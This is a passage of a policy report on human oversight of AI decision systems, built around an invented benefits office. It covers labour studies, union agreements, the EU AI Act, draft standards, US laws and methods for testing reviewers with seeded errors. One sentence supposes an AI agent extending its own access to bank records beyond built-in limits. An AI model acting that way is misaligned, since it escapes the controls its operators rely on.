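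The fall in employment came mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving, and it was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use AI to complement their work. This pattern fits the Turing trap, which one of the three researchers named, but they don't claim AI caused the fall. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They measure automation by how people use Anthropic's Claude, which may differ from how employers use AI.

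*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys of AI use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots and workers reported being more productive, yet their earnings and hours had hardly changed. The study rules out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. New tasks appeared, including overseeing AI, and some AI users moved into better-paid occupations. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard also found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among young Danes.

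The American records run about a year and a half later than the Danish result, and AI improved a great deal in that time, so the studies don't necessarily conflict. Neither is evidence that staff automatically get a share of the gains when AI makes them more productive. They will usually have to negotiate for it.

### Collective agreements

Hollywood's writers have one of the most detailed agreements on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that screenwriters welcomed the word processor, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which threatened to make their storytelling cheap. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), won terms that define who counts as a writer. As WGA (2023) summarises them, AI can't write or rewrite "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers credit and pay. A company must tell a writer if it gives her AI-generated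 material. She may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require her to.

Without these terms, a studio could generate a script with AI, hire a writer to repair it, and pay her only the lower rewrite fee. WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains that under the agreement she counts as the script's first writer.

In April 2026, members ratified a successor agreement with 90.38 per cent in favour, according to WGA (2026). It runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 protections. It also requires companies to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the provision gives it no right to payment or a veto. The actors' union also ratified a 2026 agreement with stronger protections on AI and digital replicas, Screen Daily reports.

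The union enforces the agreement, and independent arbitrators hear claims under it. The union has met every major studio about AI, as the 2023 terms require, according to its magazine, Written By. The weak point is that violations are hard to detect, because a writer may never learn that an outline she was given began as a chatbot's output. The AI terms also protect only writers whom a company hires. A separate rule requires some series to employ two writers during production besides the showrunner, and the union extended it to more series in 2026. That rule protects jobs more directly because compliance is easy to check.

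### Works councils

Works councils, which employees elect to represent them within one organisation, have strong legal rights in Germany. The Works Constitution Act requires an employer to inform the council when it plans to use AI, and lets the council bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, and the council can go to a labour court if the employer ignores it.

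However, the right to block a system depends on whether the employer can use it to monitor staff, regardless of its effect on jobs. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. When a major reorganisation eliminates jobs, a council can obtain compensation for affected workers but can't forbid the cuts. A German benefits office would come under separate laws on staff councils in public bodies, and American employees have no general equivalent.

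### Purchasing and tax

Governments can also influence AI through what they buy. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that public programmes paid for 43 per cent of the $4.9 trillion that the United States spent on health care in 2023. They propose that governments set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and buy systems that meet those goals. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to raise the share of American hospitals with electronic records from about 10 per cent to nearly all in under a decade. This shows that governments can spread a technology quickly, but not that they can pick one that helps staff. A purchasing condition also binds only the supplier and the buyer. If the benefits office stops insisting on it, caseworkers cannot enforce it unless the contract gives them rights of their own.

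Tax affects every employer at once. In 2021 the top American federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains, and employers pay payroll taxes on staff but not on software. Suppose, with invented rates, that a task costs £100 if a worker does it and £110 if software does, before a 25 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on software. The employer then pays £125 for the worker or £115.50 for the software, and so chooses software even though it uses more resources. Brynjolfsson, and Acemoglu and colleagues, would narrow this gap in tax rates.

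Only a legislature can close the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on equipment, and the tax authority, not the worker, would enforce the change. In 2025 Congress widened the gap by permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the first year. Gans objects that Acemoglu and colleagues propose policies they would want anyway, without clearly linking them to a market failure. That is fair for some of the proposals, such as looser occupational licensing, but the tax gap is a specific distortion, and correcting it doesn't require anyone to predict which tools will help workers.

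### Laws on managing workers by algorithm

An employer can also use AI to assign work, monitor staff and discipline them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe software at a call-centre contractor in Colombia that uses cameras in employees' homes to monitor them and sends managers a screenshot if someone eats at their desk. The benefits office could end up with a similar system if managers used its checks on overseers to discipline the slowest ones.

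The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the most detailed law on the subject, but it covers only platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. It bars them from processing data on workers' emotional state and requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must review the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The people who oversee these systems must have the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Caseworkers would benefit from the same protection, but the directive doesn't cover them.

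Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so courts have had almost no time to apply it. Workers have already used data protection law for similar purposes. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions had been little more than symbolic. In California, the governor vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss staff.

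### Who speaks for the applicants

None of these instruments gives benefit applicants a say. A union may often take their side, but its interests sometimes differ from theirs. Suppose the caseworkers negotiate a rule that a person must make every refusal. This protects their jobs, but in the earlier example it meant the office made 26 fewer correct decisions a week. Some applicants might accept that in exchange for a decision from a person, but others would not, and caseworkers and managers can't settle the question for them.

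The National Clients' Council is a Dutch statutory body that represents people who use benefits and employment services. It was among the claimants who challenged SyRI, a government system that searched linked records for people at risk of committing benefit fraud, and a trade union federation joined the case. In 2020, more than five years after the law behind SyRI took effect, a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. Benefit applicants would do better to have a say before a system starts.

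The benefits office could set up a paid panel of 12 recent applicants, supported by a welfare advice charity. Choosing them purely at random might miss the people who matter most, those who were wrongly refused. In the earlier example, the system wrongly refuses 7 in 100 applicants when it decides alone, so a random panel would have about a 42 per cent chance of including none of them. The office should reserve half the seats for people it has refused, and include some who gave up before finishing the form. The panel would need the error figures for each group of applicants, and the power to delay a change until the office has answered its objections in public.

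### Three terms for a staff agreement

The office's staff agreement would need terms on changes to the work, the use of caseworkers' records and the time the system saves. The drafts below are invented.

| Draft term | How the office could evade it | A tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| The office will not change who decides a type of claim, or cut review time, unless staff representatives agree or an independent arbitrator approves | The provider adjusts the system so that it classes fewer households as "in dispute", which moves files away from caseworkers without any formal change | Treat any fall of more than 10 per cent in the caseworkers' share of decisions as a change |
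| The office may use caseworkers' decisions to test the system and allocate files, but not to discipline staff or to train a replacement without a separate agreement on payment | The provider trains its next model on the records and calls this "service improvement" | Put the same limit in the provider's contract, and let an auditor whom the staff have approved inspect its training records |
| The office will dismiss nobody because of the system, and will spend half of the hours it saves on helping applicants in person | It leaves vacancies unfilled, or understates the hours it used before | Fix the starting point at 250 hours a week, and guarantee at least 200 paid caseworker hours, whoever fills them |

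The ban on dismissals would be the easiest to evade. An office with eight caseworkers that lost one a year and hired nobody would have six after two years without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in the American data, where employment of young people fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. A promise to current staff doesn't help someone who would have applied next year, so the term has to guarantee hours of work rather than particular people's jobs.

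The 200 hours come from the plan in which caseworkers spend 150 hours a week on review and the system saves the other 100. Half of the saving goes to applicants, as visits or help with documents. The other 50 hours are worth £1,500 a week at £30 an hour, and staff and the treasury can bargain over how much of that goes into pay. The applicants' panel should have a vote on this term, because otherwise staff and the treasury could split the whole saving between themselves.

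The office would have to give staff representatives monthly figures on files, hours and system updates, which they would use to enforce all three terms through the arbitrator. They should negotiate before the system goes live, while the office still needs records of caseworkers' unaided decisions to build its deferral rule. They can refuse to let the office use those records until it signs the agreement.

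## What existing laws and standards specify

When the benefits office negotiates its staff agreement, it can't waive duties that legislators impose. In late 2026 the main texts are Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act, a draft European standard on human oversight, a White House memorandum for federal agencies, and a growing number of American state laws. None of them covers all seven questions that a specification has to settle. The two EU articles describe the overseer's job most fully, but they don't apply yet.

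The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses of AI were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amendment published on 24 July, which came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules.

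Annex III includes some AI systems that control access to essential public services. In its overview, *AI Act*, the Commission uses an application for a public benefit as an example of where someone might be treated unfairly without being able to find out. An office in the EU that buys a system in 2026 to decide claims will probably still be using it in December 2027, so its contract should require the provider to meet Article 14 by then.

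### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* deals mainly with system design. Its first paragraph requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The purpose of oversight, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This differs from synergy. A caseworker who prevented wrongful refusals but let through more overpayments might serve the purpose of oversight well, even if the office made fewer right decisions in total.

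The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the benefits system to hold every refusal until a caseworker opens the file, which makes the step hard to skip. It could also write in the manual that a caseworker should open the file, but whether this happens depends on having enough caseworkers on shift.

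The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do.

| The overseer must be able to | How the benefits system could provide it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | It shows the error rate for each type of application | How much detail is enough |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Its training material includes wrong answers that caseworkers accepted | Whether awareness has to change what she does |
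| Interpret the output correctly | Each figure opens the page it came from | Whether an explanation has to help her find errors |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | She can turn a refusal into an award | How much time she has to decide |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop command leaves no payment half made | Who may give the command, and how fast the system must halt |

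The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, so a provider can argue for a weaker version of any item. The item on automation bias is already weak because it requires only awareness, and training in AI did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from wrong advice. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, the list covers only the power to change the outcome and the knowledge to use that power well. It doesn't address whether the overseer is exhausted or whether her employer rewards her for approving everything.

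The Act's recitals explain the law but create no duties themselves. One adds, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in limits that the system cannot override and keep it responsive to its operator. An AI agent that could extend its own access to bank records would not meet the first condition.

The last paragraph of Article 14 is much more exact. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. The drafters could specify a number because the rule covers one task and one kind of error.

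### What the deployer must staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. Its main staffing duty requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't specify how many people an office needs or how long they should spend on a file, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

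However, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so the provider can specify some of these missing details. If the benefits system's manual requires a trained person to review every output, and a proper review takes 15 minutes, the office needs 250 hours a week and saves nothing. A provider that is selling savings has a reason to ask for little review, while one that fears blame has a reason to demand careful review of everything, even if it knows that its customers have only a tenth of the staff needed. An office should therefore calculate how many hours of review the instructions require before it signs the contract.

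Several of the deployer's other duties would affect the invented office directly:

- It must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend the system. The manager who knew in March that the system misread redundancy payments, and let it keep refusing those claims until June, could have broken this duty.
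- It must keep the system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. If applicants can appeal after nine months, six would be too short to be of much use to them.
- It must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. The article doesn't require it to tell them whether a person read their file.
- As a public authority, it must register its use, and it may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database.

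Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before they subject staff to a high-risk system at work, but this duty does not give workers a right to refuse. The Act allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the office's staff agreement could offer stronger protections.

Article 26 describes who the overseer should be, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Each country decides how far such fines apply to its public bodies. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, is therefore partly unfair to complain that nobody has said who exactly the overseer is, or how to carry out or enforce the requirement. But McClune is right that the requirement is difficult in practice, because an inspector can penalise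 an office only by showing that its oversight fell short of wording that two reasonable people could read very differently.

| Open words | An undemanding reading | A demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Effectively" overseen | A caseworker can open and reverse any decision | Caseworkers catch most of the wrong decisions they review |
| "Appropriate and proportionate" means for the overseer | A short manual and a stop button | Error rates and separate controls for each type of application |
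| "Necessary competence" | A half-day course | Knowledge of the benefit rules, and practice on files the system got wrong |
| "Necessary support" | A number to call when the software fails | A minimum review time, and no target for files cleared |
| An "appropriate" period for keeping logs | Six months | Until the last deadline for an appeal |

### The draft European standard

A technical standard should narrow these readings. In *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German engineering association VDE expected the coming European standard to turn the legal duties into engineering and governance measures. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October as the end of the German comment period. If the Commission accepts the finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal,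 providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the duties it covers. Providers could still prove compliance in another way.

DIN's contents list for the draft includes several matters that Article 14 leaves out, one of which is "Reaction timeframe". A right to step in is useless without enough time to do so. In the Uber crash, the car sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The benefits office, by contrast, can hold letters and payments for two days to give a caseworker time to act.

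The next headings include the "technical infeasibility" of human intervention in real time, and "overload and conflict". Nobody can approve each brake adjustment a car makes, so the people responsible have to set limits beforehand or review the results afterwards. Overload is the more likely problem in an office. If the benefits system flagged 300 files on a Monday morning, a caseworker would have the authority to act on each file but no time to do so.

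The draft groups oversight measures into three classes. Retrospective review happens after the event, like the office's weekly check of 100 regular-wage decisions. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in after a signal, such as a report that a bank statement is unreadable. In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system as it works. None of the three involves a person approving every output before it takes effect, which is what many people understand by "human oversight". A separate part on remote biometric identification does cover technical ways to prevent unreviewed results.

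The draft has one heading on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing heading could matter more, since Article 14 mentions only awareness. But the draft covers the whole topic in less than a page, so it can't include a detailed test method, and an office would still have to work out much of the method itself.

Four more headings cover the overseer's powers: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". In the benefits office, a caseworker disregards an answer when she ignores it and decides the claim herself. She overrides it when she replaces a refusal with an award before the letter goes out. She reverses it when she undoes a decision that has already taken effect, which might mean restoring a payment and correcting the applicant's record with the housing department. A safe state is one in which the system has stopped with no claim half processed.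 A supplier could demonstrate a working override button and still have no way to reverse last week's decisions, so a buyer should ask to see all four.

The draft also has headings on when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer and how much risk may remain if it does. Those parts address whether to build a safeguard into the software or write it into the manual. They are unlikely to settle the office's staffing, because the standard is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems and isn't specific to any sector. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, gives this scope.

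Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), a draft international standard, was open for comment until February 2026. People may have to pay to see how experts would interpret the law. DIN sells the European draft from €105.20, which is a lot for a welfare charity that wants to check one clause.

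### Human review in American rules

The United States has no general law like Article 14. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and that it not create a new federal body to regulate AI. The framework contains no duty of human review or oversight, although Spatola counts it among the policies that rely on a human in the loop. It would leave states free to regulate their own use of AI, including in the services they provide.

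A White House memorandum of April 2025 sets rules for federal agencies' own "high-impact" uses of AI, where a system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having someone approve the output. The agency must test the system before using it, compare the expected benefit with its existing process, and stop using a system that doesn't comply. It must also provide human oversight, fail-safes, and a timely human review and appeal for people negatively affected, as Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains for health care.

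The memorandum also exempts small, short pilots and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, so outsiders can at least see where safeguards are missing.

States have mostly started by regulating their own use of AI. About 9 per cent of the bills tracked in FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) became law, and most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI* lists laws on government use in Kentucky, Maryland, Montana and Texas, among other states.

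Montana's *2-21-104. Required review* (2025), a single sentence in the Montana Code Annotated, requires a person "in an appropriate responsible position" to review any AI recommendation or decision for a government body that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer can reject or change it. The bill's sponsor told the Flathead Beacon that if an AI system found someone ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, a human worker would have to review that rejection.

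The EU text is more concerned with effective oversight than Montana's law, which requires a person to look at each decision. Under the invented office's plan, 600 regular-wage decisions go out each week without a caseworker reading them. This might be lawful under Article 14 if the office could show that its sampling and alerts made oversight effective, but Montana's law would forbid it. To comply with Montana's law, the office could keep its 45 minutes for each disputed household and 15 for each application with irregular income, and spread the remaining 25 hours over all 700 regular-wage files, giving each just over two minutes. The Montana provision sets no minimum time, however, so a twelve-second review might also comply.

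California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, sets a more exact rule for health insurance. It forbids insurers to let AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The clinician must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve treatment by itself.

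This rule treats the two kinds of error differently. Suppose that 400 of the benefits office's 1,000 applicants are ineligible, and that the system wrongly refuses 70 people and wrongly pays 30. It therefore proposes 440 refusals, of which 370 are right. Under a rule like California's, a caseworker has to decide those 440 afresh. In the earlier figures, caseworkers wrongly refuse 40 of the 600 eligible applicants (about 7 per cent) and wrongly pay 160 of the 400 ineligible ones (40 per cent). If their errors are independent of the system's, wrongful refusals fall from 70 to about 5, but wrongful awards rise from 30 to 178.

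Total errors rise from 100 to about 183. Leaving aside the caseworkers' time, the rule is worth having only if a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful award. Legislators who require a person only for refusals are making this kind of judgement, usually without stating the ratio.

The benefit also depends on the person actually making the decision. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. California's law lists what a clinician must consider, which makes a 1.2-second review hard to defend, but it sets no minimum time.

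### The rules against the seven questions

The table compares these laws and the memorandum on the questions that a working partnership has to answer.

| Question | EU AI Act | White House memorandum | Montana | California, health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the goal, and how do people measure it? | Lower risks to health, safety and rights; the provider declares the system's accuracy | The agency states the expected benefit and compares it with its existing process | Not specified | Decisions that fit the individual patient; no measure |
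| Who does which part? | Open, apart from the two-person biometric check | Open | A person reviews every output that could affect rights | A clinician makes every adverse decision on medical necessity |
| What does the overseer see, and what can she do? | Understand, interpret, override and stop; no minimum time | Oversight and fail-safes; details open | Reject or modify; nothing on information or time | Decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances; no minimum time |
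| What must the AI system do? | Allow monitoring, keep logs, stop safely | Pass tests before use | Not specified | Use the patient's own information, not just group data |
| Who answers for harm? | Provider and deployer have separate duties; no compensation scheme | Named officials accept the risk; people can appeal | A reviewer in a "responsible position"; liability open | The insurer answers to its regulator |
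| Who agreed, and who gains? | Employers inform staff; deployers inform affected people | The agency collects feedback from users and the public | Not specified | Not specified |
| How do people test and revise it? | The deployer monitors, reports and suspends | Tests before use, then monitoring | Not specified | The insurer reviews the tool's performance periodically |

The row on who gains is the emptiest. No text gives applicants or patients a vote, and none deals with the hours that a system saves. In the first row, no text expressly requires anyone to measure how accurate decisions are after caseworkers have reviewed them. An office with human oversight needs to know this, but the EU Act requires a provider to declare how accurate the system is by itself.

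### The case against oversight duties

Ben Green thinks this gap undermines the whole approach. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep discretion to depart from an algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

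A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to evade, since having one person click "confirm" may be enough to exempt a system. A rule that preserves discretion lets a caseworker disagree with the system but doesn't help her judge when she should. Requiring "meaningful" human input is a better aim, but a legal requirement doesn't give people the ability to provide it.

Green's first objection is that the evidence suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. His second follows from the first: if oversight doesn't work, requiring it legitimises flawed systems, because it reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Suppose a journalist asks the head of the benefits office about the system's 70 wrongful refusals a week. The head can truthfully answer that a caseworker can override any of them, and the journalist might not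 ask how many the caseworkers actually override.

The first objection is too broad, since the doctors who read spinal X-rays did better with AI than either the doctors or the AI did alone. But when the AI alone outperformed people alone, people using AI did worse on average than the AI alone, so it is reasonable to ask an agency to show that its own overseers are an exception.

That is roughly what Green proposes. In the first of two stages, an agency has to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. In the second, the public reviews these justifications, and the agency can't adopt the system without democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the applicant, who currently has to show that something went wrong, to the agency, which has to justify the system before using it. The White House memorandum includes part of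 the first stage, since it requires tests and a comparison with the existing process, but it has no equivalent of the second.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that even an imperfect duty creates someone to hold to account. The Uber drivers in Amsterdam won partly because data protection law restricts solely automated decisions and the court did not count symbolic human involvement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Both rulings depend on the restriction on "solely" automated decisions. Green's survey treats that wording as a weak safeguard, but without the restriction the people affected would have had a weaker case or none.

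The reply is strongest when the duty falls on an organisation. Article 26 places it on the deployer, which breaks the law if it assigns oversight to someone without time or support. Montana's wording is riskier because an agency might blame an error on the reviewer in the "responsible position". Such a duty could create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

Green's proposal can delay the use of systems that make fewer errors than people do. In the invented office, caseworkers get 100 more applications wrong each week than the system does. If approval took six months and the system would otherwise have decided alone, applicants would receive about 2,600 extra wrong decisions. An approval process that examines only the new system leaves out the errors caseworkers already make. It would be fairer to require the same evidence about unaided caseworkers, and to let the office try the system on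 a small, closely watched share of applications while it waits for approval.

A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping the general duty, so that applicants have something to rely on in court, and also requiring agencies to publish evidence that their overseers catch errors. Judges could use that evidence to decide whether an agency had met the general duty.

### Why legislators choose vague words

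Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the details in advance, from standards in the legal sense, which leave a judge or inspector to apply a general term to the facts. A 30 mph speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Articles 14 and 26 consist mostly of standards.

One reason is that a single text has to cover very different work. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and identifying people from biometric data. A nine-minute minimum for review might suit an ordinary benefits claim, but it would be too short for one involving a disputed household and meaningless for a safety system that has to act within a second. Responsibility is also spread over several organisations. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing* notes that developers, deployers and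 data providers often share the work, and describes legislators as trying to regulate "a blurry moving target".

Precise terms also become outdated. A legislature that expected a system to make one recommendation per decision might have required a person to approve every output. With today's agents, the same rule would require the overseer to approve every step, which would lead to approval fatigue. The term "effectively overseen" still makes sense for an agent, although it now calls for different measures.

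People can also meet an exact number without serving its purpose. If the law required nine minutes of review, a hurried caseworker could leave the file open while she did something else, and the record would show full compliance.

Vague requirements also cause problems, mostly for people other than those who wrote the law. Until a court or regulator interprets "necessary support", a cautious office may pay for review that achieves nothing, while a careless one may spend too little and make errors that harm its applicants. Legislators have written exact rules for narrow uses. The two-person biometric check and California's rule on medical necessity each deal with one decision, and the aviation agency can define levels of authority in detail because it regulates one industry. FPF found that state lawmakers were moving in 2025 from broad frameworks like Colorado's towards narrower measures for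 particular uses.

A benefits office that has only the broad text to work from can define the vague terms for itself before it starts, and record its reasons. An inspector cannot check "Caseworkers have adequate support," but she can test "Caseworkers have 45 minutes for each disputed household, because in our trial those with 20 minutes missed twice as many errors" against the rota and the trial's results.

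## Testing the arrangement and revising it as AI improves

If the benefits office cites its own trial to justify allowing 45 minutes for each disputed household, it has to run that trial and repeat it when the system changes. A practitioner's article on the legal news site Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control": the promise in a policy, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. The office has made promises to staff and applicants and has set review times and stop commands to carry them out, but it needs tests to show whether these mechanisms work.

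### Three measurements on the same files

The office starts with the audit that Amoei and colleagues proposed, in which a caseworker and the system decide the same files separately. It uses 1,000 recent files in their usual mix. A different caseworker, who won't remember the file, then decides each one with the system's answer on screen, in the time and with the interface that staff normally have. Reviewers then establish the right answer without knowing where each decision came from.

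When all three answers agree, the file can't affect the comparison, so reviewers can concentrate on files where the answers differ. If errors are independent, the unaided caseworker and the system disagree on 260 of the 1,000 files. Reviewers should still check a sample of the files where all three answers agree, since a shared error harms the applicant just as much.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Without the AI-alone figure, a hospital might have credited the partnership with cancers that the software would have found by itself.

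Suppose the office's test shows that when the system is right and the caseworkers who review every decision are wrong, they yield to it 70 per cent of the time. If errors are independent, there are 180 such files a week, and the caseworkers overturn the right answer in 54 of them. To beat the system, they must correct more than 54 of the 80 errors they could catch, out of the 100 it makes.

### Seeded errors

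In daily work, an error that a caseworker misses looks the same as a decision she rightly approved. Seeded errors avoid this problem. The office takes old files that the system got wrong, changes the names and dates, and puts them in the queue with the wrong answer attached. The software blocks any letter or payment from these files. Caseworkers know that the office does this but not which files it has planted.

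Some of the planted errors should be omissions, where the system fails to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. The study was small and used an unusually high proportion of AI errors, but it points to a weakness that an office would miss if it planted only wrong figures.

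The number of seeded errors matters a great deal. If caseworkers catch a proportion *p* of *n* seeded errors, the approximate 95 per cent interval for their true catch rate is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46 to 74% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55 to 65% |

The caseworkers need to catch more than 54 per cent of errors. If they catch 60 per cent in a test with 50 seeded errors, the interval around that result runs from well below 54 per cent to well above it, so the test is inconclusive. With 400 seeded errors, the whole interval lies above 54 per cent, though only just. The 54 per cent threshold also depends on how often caseworkers yield to correct answers, which the office has had to estimate too. If they actually yield 65 per cent of the time, they overturn 63 correct answers a week, and a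 60 per cent catch rate is too low.

Seeding 16 errors a week would produce 400 in 25 weeks and, at nine minutes each, take about two and a half hours of review time a week. Seeding many more would give an answer sooner, but caseworkers who see errors more often than usual may become more alert. The draft European standard covers testing for automation bias too briefly to settle choices like these.

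The results are much better for judging the arrangement than for judging individuals. Splitting 400 seeded errors between five caseworkers gives each of them 80, which leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on each person's result. A ranking of staff based on those figures would mostly reflect chance.

### Reading the override rate

A caseworker could catch every seeded error by rejecting everything, so the office also has to record her overrides and have reviewers check whether each one was right. Campagner and colleagues proved that a person adds accuracy to a stronger system only if her overrides are right more often than wrong.

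The override rate by itself shows very little. Two offices could each decide 1,000 claims and correctly override the system on ten. In the first, the system made ten errors and caseworkers caught them all. In the second, it made 100 and they caught ten. Both offices have an override rate of 1 per cent, but the second issued 90 wrong decisions. If each office planted 50 errors, caseworkers in the first would catch nearly all of them and those in the second about five.

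*Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible reasons for a rate near zero, including easy cases and a workflow that leaves no chance to disagree. A high rate is also ambiguous, because people tired of alerts may dismiss them without looking.

### Outcomes and publication

Appeals provide a check from outside the office, but they arrive late and reveal only some errors. The system wrongly refuses 70 applicants each week. If a quarter of them appeal, the office learns of 17 or 18 of its 100 weekly errors. Almost nobody appeals an award they should not have received. The office therefore needs to review a random sample of both refusals and awards, and should also look at cases where people were refused and then reapplied successfully.

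Frontline staff can't be expected to notice a high error rate from the cases in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, but when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

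The office should publish its error rates for each type of claim and each group of applicants, the catch rate with its uncertainty interval, the share of overrides that were right, and the number of decisions nobody read. It should also state which system version it tested and give the error rate of unaided caseworkers for comparison.

### A partnership tested on 105,934 women

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a partnership between radiologists and AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups, and later excluded 19. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first assessed each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the risk, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

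*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one, after screening failed to detect them.

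| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

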